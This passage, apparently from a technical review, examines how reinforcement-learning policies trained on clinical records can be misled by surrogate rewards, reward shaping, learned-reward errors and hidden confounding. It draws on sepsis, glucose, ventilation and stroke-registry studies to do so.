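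|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 600 | 30 (5%) | 400 | 120 (30%) | 150 |
| With the drug | 800 | 104 (13%) | 200 | 76 (38%) | 180 |

A reward learned from patients under usual care would equal the survival rate for each score, which is 0.95 for a good score and 0.70 for a poor one. The return is then 0.85 for usual care and 0.90 for the drug. By this estimate, the drug prevents five deaths per hundred patients, but it actually causes three additional deaths. The proxy gap is zero for usual care, which supplied the data, and eight percentage points for the drug.

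The usual checks would not detect this problem. The score predicts survival equally well in both groups: in each, survival is 25 points higher among patients with good scores than among those with poor scores. Retraining the reward on an equal mix of treated and untreated patients would still leave the drug ahead by 4.6 points. Confounding isn't the cause, since the numbers would be the same if a trial had assigned the drug at random. A drug that improved only the score would also have a return of 0.90, although 15% of patients would die, as before.

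*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Its example is a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, abnormal heart rhythms associated with cardiac death. The drug reduced the arrhythmias and was approved, but later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths.

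Prentice's condition is harder to meet in reinforcement learning than in a drug trial. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that a marker may meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another. A trial compares two treatments, but a sepsis reward has to rank every policy an algorithm might build from 25 doses over eighteen steps. The return–mortality curve depends on the same condition, because it assumes that patients with a given return will die at the same rate under the new policy as under clinicians.

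Meeting the criteria doesn't rule out a reward that favours worse treatment. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. If severity of illness affects both, treated and untreated patients with the same score may differ in how ill they are, so comparing them isn't equivalent to an experiment that sets the score. A 2024 reporting guideline for trials with surrogate endpoints, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use.

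### Blood pressure, glucose and oxygen

Intensive care has real examples, and they involve measurements that clinical rewards use.

Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure, partly because their bodies make too much nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels. The drug 546C88 blocks the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor* describes an early trial in which doctors kept mean blood pressure at 70 mmHg or above while giving less of the usual vasopressors. *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study* (2004) reports a larger trial in 124 intensive care units, where doctors adjusted the dose to hold blood pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg and tried to withdraw other vasopressors. After 28 days, 59% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 49% on placebo, and the trial stopped early.

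*Vasopressor Therapy*, a 2024 review, notes that 546C88 had the expected effect on blood pressure. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* attributes most of the extra deaths to cardiovascular failure, possibly because the drug narrowed blood vessels too much. Blood pressure depends on both blood flow and vessel resistance, so it can rise while the heart pumps less. Reduced cardiac output was among the adverse events. *medR*'s sample reward treats 75 mmHg as ideal and penalises vasopressor doses, so it would have favoured 546C88 on both counts, unless its code also treated the new drug as a vasopressor.

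Many critically ill patients have high blood glucose, and those with higher glucose die more often. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* describes a 2001 trial of 1,548 surgical patients at one hospital that found tight control with insulin reduced deaths. A second trial, among medical patients at the same centre, found no reduction in deaths, but many professional bodies recommended tight control and hospitals adopted it quickly. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) then reported the results of NICE-SUGAR, a trial of 6,104 patients. The tight-control group had a target of 81 to 108 mg/dL, and the other group had a target of 180 or less. By day 90, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, compared with 24.9% of the other group.

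Tight control improved glucose itself. The average morning level was 118 mg/dL with it and 145 without, according to ClinCalc's *NICE-SUGAR Brief Summary* (2013). But 6.8% of the tightly controlled patients had a severe episode of low glucose, compared with 0.5% of the others. Low glucose may have caused some of the deaths, though the trial can't establish that. A reward that penalised it heavily might have ranked the two groups correctly, but a reward that adds up hourly scores gives one dangerous hour little weight against days of good readings. Glucose is also one of the measurements that *DeepEN* rewards.

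In the third example, the ARDS Network's ventilator trial, the treatment that looked worse at first saved lives. The trial enrolled patients whose lungs were failing to supply enough oxygen. Arroliga (2000), one of the network's investigators, reports that 31.0% died with small breaths of 6 mL per kilogram of body weight and 39.8% with the traditional 12 mL. Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018) gives group sizes of 432 and 429, so about 134 and 171 patients died. Yet Relias Media's *Ventilator Use in Acute Lung Injury and Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* notes that the patients given small breaths needed more oxygen and more pressure from the ventilator for the first several days. A reward for good oxygenation with little support would therefore have favoured the large breaths early on. Liu and colleagues' reward depends on oxygen saturation, which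 doctors can keep up by giving more oxygen, so it is less clear how that reward would have ranked the two treatments.

| Trial | Better on the measure | Deaths | Comparison group | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Septic shock | 546C88 (blood pressure) | 259 of 439 (59.0%) | Placebo | 174 of 358 (48.6%) |
| NICE-SUGAR | Tight control (glucose) | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | Conventional control | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) |
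| ARDS Network | Large breaths (early oxygenation) | About 171 of 429 (39.8%) | Small breaths | About 134 of 432 (31.0%) |

These are well-known failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often such measures mislead. Raising a very low blood pressure or treating very high glucose is still ordinary good care. A learned reward that combines dozens of measurements might also have picked up some of the harm, such as the fall in cardiac output with 546C88, if the database recorded it. But its estimate of the outcome at a blood pressure of 75 would still have come from patients who reached that pressure in the usual ways.

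### What optimisation adds

Doctors have medical reasons for choosing which treatments to compare in a trial. A learning algorithm instead searches a huge number of policies for the one with the highest return, so it is likely to find treatments whose benefit the reward overestimates.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this failure relative to a base policy, which in medicine would be the clinicians' usual practice. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy reaches. It is *hackable* if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy.

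One test used a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the true reward reflects the patient's health and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The two rewards were correlated under the base policy, which had a true return of about −73,000. Training on the true reward improved that return to −43,000, while training on the proxy lowered it to −599,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each under the base policy $\pi_b$, and $\mu$ for how often a policy reaches each combination of state and action. Then

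$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_b})}\right)$$

where $J$ is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy takes patients from the states and treatments seen under the base policy. Take a correlation of 0.8. If a policy raises the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations with a $\chi^2$ of 0.36, the true reward must rise by at least 0.175. If it raises the proxy by a full standard deviation but has a $\chi^2$ of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the larger apparent gain no longer rules out harm.

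The theorem requires the new policy never to do anything the base policy doesn't, which is a form of the overlap condition for importance sampling. When the weights are ratios of this kind, the effective sample size is roughly $n/(1+\chi^2)$, so a $\chi^2$ of 4 leaves 20% of the sample. Clinical studies compute effective sample size over whole courses of treatment, where the divergence is at least as large as in this theorem, so their figures can't be used directly in the formula. The value of $r$ is also unknown in a hospital. Still, a policy that few patients' records resemble has little protection against either gap.

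Staying close to clinicians' doses at each step may not be enough. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range because the small differences accumulated. Penalising differences in dose gave true returns no better than the base policy's, whereas penalising differences in the states and doses that patients experienced gave a true return of −47,600, close to the result of training on the true reward.

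Optimising a flawed reward can also help at first and do harm later. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained policies on imperfect rewards in small artificial environments, optimising more strongly in stages. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it can't be used to estimate the risk in medicine. But the pattern is another reason to prefer modest departures from clinical practice, such as Lee and colleagues' diuretic policy.

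### Small errors and large losses

A learned reward can have a small average error and still favour a much worse policy. Suppose doctors treat 99% of a group of very sick patients, and 60% of those survive. They leave 1% untreated, and 10% of those survive. A reward model predicts survival correctly for treated patients, but it was trained on few untreated patients and predicts 70% survival for them. It is wrong by 60 points on 1% of the data, so its average error is 0.6 points. The policy that maximises this reward treats nobody, and survival falls from about 60% to 10%. If doctors had left only one patient in a thousand untreated, the average error would be 0.06 points, but survival would still fall by about 50 points.

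*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learned reward's low error on the training data does not bound the loss of the policy optimised for it. Testing the reward on new patients from the same hospital doesn't help, because hardly any of them go untreated either. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) likewise notes that a test set can only confirm that a reward is accurate for similar data, and optimising the reward changes the data.

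We can bound the loss from errors in the reward model if the data cover the alternative treatments. For a single decision in one group of patients, if doctors gave each treatment to at least a fraction $p$ of the group, an average error of $\varepsilon$ can lead to a loss of at most $\varepsilon/p$. In the example this bound is 0.6/0.01, or 60 points, which is too large to be useful. Guaranteeing a loss below one point would require an average error below 0.01 points. The requirement is stricter over a long course of treatment, because few patients complete one exactly as a policy would advise.

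### When extra rewards are harmless

Some of the intermediate rewards that researchers add are provably safe. In *potential-based shaping*, each step earns an extra

$$\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the patient's state. As with *medR*'s potentials, nearly all of these amounts cancel, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, and a policy can affect only the first term. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, note that this term shrinks to nothing as the course becomes infinitely long.

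Hospital stays are short, however, and 83% of the final potential remains after eighteen steps with a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose there is no discounting, survival earns 1, and the potential is a health score from 0 to 1. Under one policy, 85% of patients survive and the average final score is 0.5, for a total of 1.35. Under another, 83% survive and the average final score is 0.6, for a total of 1.43. With the potential added, the second policy ranks higher even though fewer patients survive. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every course, whether the patient lives or dies, prevents this. Nearly all of *medR*'s signal comes from the final potential, so its potentials aren't a harmless addition to another reward.

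Shaping can also distort a return–mortality curve without changing which policy is best. When the final potential is set to zero, each patient's return falls by their starting health score. A survivor who arrived with a score of 0.2 has a return of 0.8, while one who arrived with 0.9 has a return of 0.1. The sickest survivors then have the highest returns, and a curve fitted across patients would reflect how sick they were on arrival as well as whether they survived.

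Any added reward that isn't a difference of potentials can change the best policy in some environment. One example is a bonus for each step with normal glucose. If two patients recover equally well, one over six steps and the other over eighteen, the slower recovery can earn three times the total bonus. Shaping with a difference of potentials preserves the best policy for the original reward, but it doesn't fix an original reward that is a poor surrogate for patient benefit.

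### Comparing reward functions directly

Training a policy on a learned reward and seeing how well it performs is a slow way to test the reward, and a bad result could be the fault of the training. Gleave and colleagues proposed a direct comparison called EPIC. It first removes the effect of any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

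Here $s'$ is the next state, $S$ and $S'$ are random states, and $A$ is a random action, all three drawn independently. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

A small distance between two rewards limits the loss from optimising one instead of the other, but only if the transitions used to compare them cover what the optimised policies would do. If transitions are up to $K$ times as common under those policies as in the comparison data, the bound is $K$ times larger. The bound is also loose, because with a discount factor of 0.99 it multiplies the distance by 1,600 before counting $K$ or the size of the rewards.

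Because EPIC pairs states at random, it also tests rewards on impossible events, such as a patient going instantly from deep shock to normal blood pressure. A learned reward has no sensible value for such events. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can lead EPIC to rank rewards wrongly. In a test with a simulated robot arm, EPIC put a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), but the policy trained on the preference reward scored 33 and the one trained on the regression reward scored 82. The paper's own method, DARD, uses a model of what can happen next and ranked the two correctly. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, which could be a problem with hourly steps in intensive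 care.

STARC has stronger guarantees. Its distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike, and otherwise it gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst possible loss. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A STARC distance correlated with the actual loss at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

None of these methods can measure the distance from a reward to patient benefit, because nobody can write patient benefit as a reward function. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping rewards trained by different methods or on different data, reasoning that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. In medicine, such agreement would be weak evidence if all the rewards came from the same hospital's records and shared the gaps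 in them. Skalse and colleagues say that their method needs only samples of what happens after each action, and that these are always available in reinforcement learning. But hospital records contain such samples only for treatments that doctors gave.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that the reward sometimes matters much less than this implies. The researchers took standard datasets, mostly from simulated robots, and replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents. On many datasets, policies trained on the wrong rewards did better than the behaviour recorded in the data, and a few did better than policies trained on the true reward.

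Their explanation is that many offline algorithms, like conservative Q-learning, are pessimistic about actions missing from the data, so they learn to stay in situations that appear in the data for as long as possible, whatever the reward. This produces good behaviour if the data have a helpful bias. In one task, a one-legged robot has to hop without falling, and each recording stops when it falls. Long recordings therefore show good hopping, and an algorithm that avoids reaching the end of a recording also avoids falling.

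Without that bias, the effect largely disappears. In another task, where every recording has the same length, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitating the data. Policies trained on wrong rewards also did worse than those trained on true rewards when the data came from a mixture of policies, because there were many ways to stay within the data and not all were good.

Li and colleagues mention health care as a field where qualified people produce the data, so a pessimistic algorithm with a flawed reward might still learn something close to competent care. This supports using cautious offline methods in medicine. But they also warn that the bias can be harmful, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. Intensive-care records end both when patients die and when they recover enough to leave, so an algorithm that treats every early ending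 as a step outside the data would penalise a quick recovery as much as a quick death.

Li and colleagues found that training on a reversed reward can still produce a good policy, even though scoring policies with that reward would rank the good ones last. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward is sound. Li and colleagues recommend routinely training on wrong rewards as a control, to show how much of a policy's performance comes from the reward and how much from the data. They could run each policy in their benchmarks to measure its true return, but clinical researchers working only from records cannot.

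## How much apparent improvement comes from who was treated, not from the treatment?

A policy can look better than clinicians because of which patients got which treatments, even if the reward is exactly what patients want. Doctors give stronger treatment to the patients they worry about, and those patients do worse on average. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication* because the indication, or reason for treatment, also affects the outcome. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* uses a Korean stroke registry in which patients with an irregular heartbeat who took anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots, had about one more recurrent stroke per hundred patients than those who didn't, probably because their first strokes were more severe (an average severity score of 6.8 against 4.2).

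A policy that avoids such a treatment can then appear to save lives, as in the earlier example with unrecorded severity.

### Repeated decisions

Earlier treatment changes a patient's condition, which then influences later treatment. Fluids given at noon may raise blood pressure by four o'clock, and the four o'clock reading affects whether the doctor starts a vasopressor. If an analyst ignores that reading, the vasopressor's estimated effect is confounded. But adjusting for the reading in an ordinary regression hides the part of the fluids' benefit that came from raising blood pressure. Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoid both errors by handling one decision at a time, provided the data include everything that influenced both the treatment decisions and the outcome.

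In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) use the term *sequential ignorability* for the assumption that, at each step, among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how each patient would do under each option. They consider it almost always false when the rule used to choose treatments is unknown. Clinicians act on what they see and what patients tell them, and little of that gets coded. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, while also making the sepsis harder to survive.

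Modelling care as a Markov decision process doesn't remove confounding, and Zhao warns against treating that assumption as proof that it has been removed. Modelling care this way can even make confounding worse, because a reason for treatment that is recorded in the database but left out of the state is missing from the evaluation too.

### A stroke registry and fourteen rewards

Kihun Rhee's stroke study used a registry of 20 large referral hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after a change in national guidelines in 2018. Each patient has two decision points, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. The six treatment options are combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, including none of them. Clinicians gave 59% of patients two antiplatelet drugs and only 2.5% an anticoagulant alone. The learned policy chose an anticoagulant alone much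 more often for patients with an irregular heartbeat, which is the main reason for the effective sample size of 0.21% mentioned earlier. Rhee therefore relied on FQE.

The outcome is the modified Rankin Scale (mRS) three months after the stroke, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The standard final reward is

$$r=-\frac{\text{mRS}}{6}-0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{death}]+0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{mRS}\le 1]$$

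An earlier reward depends on how the severity score changes in the first 24 hours, but about 80% of records lack that score and count as zero.

Rhee tried 14 rewards in all. One adds a penalty of 0.2 if the patient's severity score worsens by at least four points within 72 hours. Others subtract the patient's prognosis. For these, a model predicts each patient's mRS from 743 variables that exclude treatment, and the final reward becomes

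$$r'=-\frac{\text{mRS}-\hat f(x_0)}{6}$$

where $x_0$ is the admission data and $\hat f$ the prediction. A patient who does better than predicted earns a positive reward, however ill they were on arrival. The model explained 70% of the variation in outcomes, and subtracting its predictions cut the correlation between reward and admission severity from −0.52 to −0.05.

| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% interval |
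|---|---|---|
| Three months, standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| With penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Prognosis subtracted from final reward | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Prognosis subtracted from final reward and penalty | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| One year, standard | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| One year, prognosis subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

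The one-year results come from 35,744 patients with longer follow-up. Rhee concludes that the apparent gains came mostly from *reward-embedded confounding*. On this account, the standard reward reflects both how sick patients were on arrival and how well treatment worked, so differences in initial sickness show up in the evaluation as treatment benefit.

To find out which adjustment mattered, Rhee used a factorial design, which tests changes both separately and together.

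| Final reward | No penalty | Penalty for early worsening | Penalty with prognosis subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0101 | Not reported |
| Prognosis subtracted | +0.0033 | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

With the penalty in place, adjusting the final reward lowers the estimate by 0.0167, which is 219% of the overall fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. The share exceeds 100% because adjusting the final reward alone takes the estimate well below zero, and adjusting the penalty too then raises it partway back. Without the penalty, adjusting the final reward lowers the estimate by only 0.0036.

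### Why subtracting prognosis shouldn't matter

There is a problem with Rhee's explanation. A policy can't change the condition in which patients arrive, so subtracting a function of admission data shifts every policy's value by the same amount. If $J$ is a policy's true return before the subtraction and $J'$ its return afterwards, then for any two policies

$$J'(\pi_1)-J'(\pi_2)=J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)$$

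Suppose patients average 1.70 on the mRS under clinicians and would average 1.66 under the new policy, and the average prediction is 1.70. Subtracting the prediction gives averages of 0 and −0.04, which still differ by 0.04. So if Rhee had evaluated the same two policies exactly, subtracting prognosis would not have changed the gain, and the fall must have another cause.

The gains may differ because Rhee trained a new policy for each reward. When the final reward changed, the effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5%. The reward isn't in the formula for effective sample size, so the two policies were different. A small gain for the second policy therefore doesn't show that the first policy's gain was false.

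The adjusted three-month reward also drops the death penalty and the bonus for a good recovery. If a policy prevented one death per hundred patients, the death penalty alone would add 0.003 to its value, nearly as much as the fall from +0.0069 to +0.0033. But these differences can't explain the one-year results, because neither of the one-year final rewards had those terms.

That leaves estimation error, and the factorial results contain good evidence of it. The last two cells in the bottom row have the same final reward, and their penalties differ only by a function of admission data. Their estimates should be the same apart from any effect of retraining, but they differ by 0.0090, more than the original gain of 0.0069. The estimate of −0.0065 is also suspicious, because its interval (−0.0111 to −0.0019) puts the policy below clinicians on the reward it was trained to maximise. A policy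 could do about as well as clinicians by imitating them, so either training or evaluation went wrong by roughly the size of the effects under study. Even with the adjusted final reward and no penalty, the doubly robust and FQE estimates differed by 0.007, twice the estimated gain.

The error may still have been confounding by indication. The prognosis model used 743 variables, while the policy's state had 421. If some of the variables missing from the state affected both treatment and outcome, FQE would have counted patients' good prognosis as a benefit of the treatments they received. Subtracting prognosis would remove much of that error. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, it would reduce the estimated gain from nine lives per hundred to zero, provided the prognosis model included severity.

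An appendix supports this reading. Rhee fitted separate outcome models for 40,571 patients who took statins and 4,403 who didn't, then compared their predictions for the same patients. Statins appeared to improve the outcome by 0.0355 on the reward scale, but by only 0.0088 after subtracting prognosis. No policy was retrained and no reward terms were dropped, so the fall has to be estimation error, presumably because the models hadn't fully adjusted for how ill patients were. However, the 0.0355 figure is equivalent to 0.21 mRS points, which is hard to reconcile with another appendix that reports an unadjusted benefit of 0.006 points for the same number of patients.

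Rhee is probably right that prognosis inflated the gains, but this happened through the estimation gap, not through a separate kind of confounding inside the reward. The study is still a useful warning, because an estimated improvement with a p-value of 0.0002 did not hold up after a change that would not have affected an exact evaluation. But it doesn't establish that the learned policies were no better than clinicians.

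Rhee adapted *double machine learning*, which subtracts both prognosis from the outcome and predicted treatment from the actual treatment. Rhee did only the first step because 90% of patients took statins, which left too little variation in treatment for the second. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could absorb up to 27% of a real treatment effect. Allowing for the full 27% raises +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still small.

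### The E-value and the size of the gain

Rhee argues that ordinary hidden confounding can't easily explain the +0.0101 estimate, because its E-value is 18.4. An *E-value* is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away an observed effect. It is calculated from a risk ratio $RR$, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other:

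$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

A risk ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 3.4.

E-values are calculated from risk ratios, so Rhee had to convert the difference in returns into one. Rhee divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential, which makes the E-value depend on how precise the estimate is. There were 15 evaluation runs on overlapping data, and the E-value is 18 if they count as 3 independent results, 36 if they count as 5, and 302 if they count as 15. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and that the resulting E-values are probably too high.

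A more common conversion divides the effect by the outcome's standard deviation, which is 1.7 mRS points here. If we ignore the reward's extra terms, the gain of +0.0101 is about 0.06 points, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. A weak unrecorded factor could therefore explain the whole gain, without any special kind of confounding that E-values miss.

Rhee also compares the gains with a *minimal important difference*, the smallest change that matters clinically, taken as one mRS point, or 0.167 on the reward scale. The standard estimate is 4% of that difference, and the fully adjusted estimate is 1.5%. These percentages compare an average over all patients with a change in one patient, so a small percentage doesn't mean the gain is negligible. An average gain of 0.04 mRS points could mean that four patients in a hundred improve by a whole point and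 the rest don't change, which would be well worth having if it were real. Rhee accepts that effects too small for the study to detect could matter across a population.

The study's other analyses offer little evidence of a large gain. In an initial comparison under a common reward, none of five families of algorithms showed an improvement. On the full registry, with 116,215 usable admissions and a different reward, the estimated gain was +0.0024, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.006. Three treatment comparisons also found no significant reduction in further ischaemic strokes, which are caused by a blocked artery. The drugs are mainly meant to prevent these strokes, so disability at three months may be a poor measure of their benefit.

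It is unclear how far the findings apply elsewhere, because they come from one registry of Korean referral hospitals where care already follows guidelines closely. The task is also barely sequential, since 414 of the 421 state features hardly change between the two decisions. Of the other seven, six record treatment and one is the 24-hour severity score, which most records lack. Rhee is the sole author and works for JLK, a medical AI company, although a finding that AI brings no clear improvement does not obviously serve the company's commercial interests.

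### Whether reweighted patients look alike

In the standard sepsis task, analysts can check part of the adjustment without looking at outcomes. If the estimated treatment probabilities are right, weighting patients by the inverse of those probabilities should make the treatment groups similar in age, lactate and other recorded variables, a property called *covariate balance*.

Spear, Pope and Sebire, in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied the check to the sepsis task and found no earlier sepsis study that had done so. For each pair of dose sequences, they divided the difference between the groups' weighted averages by its standard error. Values below 0.25 conventionally count as balanced. They also tested whether weighting at least made the groups more alike.

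The full task did not meet the 0.25 standard. Weighting improved balance for the first three steps in the training data but only the first two in the test data, which cover eight hours of a course that can last 72. When the choice was limited to the five fluid doses, weighting improved balance for the first four steps in the test data. Spear and colleagues then shortened the courses and refitted the treatment probabilities. The table shows the number of steps at which weighting improved balance.

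| Longest course allowed | All 25 actions, training | All 25 actions, test | Fluids only, training | Fluids only, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 steps | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 13 steps | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Two common remedies for extreme weights, capping them and dividing them by their sum, appeared to greatly improve balance throughout the course, but only because they returned the comparison to the unweighted patients. Late in a course, nearly every weight reaches the cap, so nearly all patients count equally. Hardly any two patients share a long sequence of doses, so dividing by the sum often means dividing one patient's weight by itself, which gives a weight of 1.

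Spear and colleagues conclude that either existing studies are at high risk of bias, because of hidden confounding or badly estimated treatment probabilities, or current balance measures can't assess such long courses of treatment. Either way, they argue, nobody can call these studies statistically robust.

A third explanation for the imbalance after the first step is that different doses should lead to different later states. The check compares patients who received different doses. If vasopressors raise blood pressure, patients who got them at the first step should have higher pressure at the second, even with perfect weights. The check was derived as if earlier doses had no effect on later states. A fairer check would compare patients who had the same doses up to some point and then received different ones.

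Good balance wouldn't rule out hidden confounding either, although Spear and colleagues suggest that the check can detect it. Correct probabilities based on the recorded variables will balance those variables even if doctors also acted on something unrecorded. The study does establish that the weights become too unstable to check after a few steps, which is consistent with the tiny effective sample sizes in other sepsis studies.

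### How far hidden confounding could move the estimate

Since no test can rule out hidden reasons for treatment, some researchers assume a limit on their influence and work out which policy values remain possible. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, express the limit as a number $\Gamma$ of at least 1:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\big)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)}\le\Gamma$$

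In the formula, $u$ is whatever the doctor knew that is not in the database, and knowing $u$ can change the odds of a treatment by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma=1$, there is no hidden confounding.

Suppose that, for a single decision, half of the patients who look alike in the database receive a drug, and 80% of those treated survive. The usual estimate of survival if everyone were treated is then 80%. If $\Gamma=2$, a patient's true chance of getting the drug could be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds. In the worst case, doctors favoured patients who would do well on the drug, and only 60% of the untreated patients would have survived with it. In the best case, 90% would have. Treating everyone could therefore give a survival rate anywhere from 70% to 85%, and more data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

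The range widens quickly as the number of decisions grows. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. Half of the patients have a hidden trait that guarantees a good outcome, and the rest do badly whether or not they are treated. At each step, doctors are slightly more likely to treat patients with the trait. Among patients treated at all $T$ steps, the odds of a good outcome are $\Gamma^{T/2}$. Off-policy evaluation takes the rate implied by those odds as the value of always treating, although the true value is 50%.

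| Decisions | Estimate with $\Gamma=1.2$ | Estimate with $\Gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 59% |
| 5 | 61% | 85% |
| 18 | 84% | 99.8% |

With $\Gamma=1.2$, doctors treat 52% of patients with the trait and 48% of the others at each step, a difference few people would notice on a ward. Over eighteen steps, this difference makes a useless treatment appear to raise the rate of good outcomes from 50% to 84%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that bounds allowing for hidden confounding at every decision become uninformative after a few periods for any realistic $\Gamma$.

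The size of the error depends on whether the hidden factor persists. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, first consider factors that arise afresh at each step, such as an accident during treatment. With $H$ steps, a reward of up to 1 at each, and $\Gamma=1+\varepsilon$, they show that an error proportional to $\varepsilon H$ is unavoidable in the worst case, even with unlimited data. FQE's worst-case error grows no faster than $\varepsilon H^2$. If the factor persists, as an unrecorded genetic condition would, FQE can be wrong by an amount comparable to the whole range of possible values. This can happen even when doctors do not consider the factor in choosing treatment, because the recorded state no longer contains everything from the past that affects the future.

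Stronger assumptions can give narrower bounds. Kallus and Zhou assume that hidden factors are either fixed for each patient or arise afresh at each step, and that earlier treatment does not change them. They prove that their bounds are as narrow as the data and these assumptions permit, and test the bounds on small artificial problems. Hidden severity in sepsis would violate the assumptions, since treatment is meant to change how sick the patient is.

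Namkoong and colleagues instead assume that hidden factors affect only one known decision. Their example is whether to give antibiotics when a sepsis patient arrives. They assume the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulator with at most five steps, they compared giving antibiotics at once with withholding them at first. They set the true hidden confounding at $\Gamma=5$, and with their bounds they could still conclude that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. With a cruder bound, they could conclude this only up to 1.75.

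They also simulated language treatment for children with autism, with two decisions and confounding only at the second. In simulations where adjusting treatment to the child's progress was the worse policy, standard evaluation still ranked it first at $\Gamma=2$. The bounds correctly showed that confounding could account for its whole apparent advantage. These results are encouraging for short problems where only one decision may be confounded, but in the standard sepsis task doctors may act on unrecorded information at every step.

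In *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) modify fitted-Q-evaluation (FQE) to give a worst-case estimate when new hidden confounders may arise at every step, and they apply the method to MIMIC-III sepsis records. It works with ordinary prediction software, so clinical researchers could report worst-case bounds beside their usual estimates.

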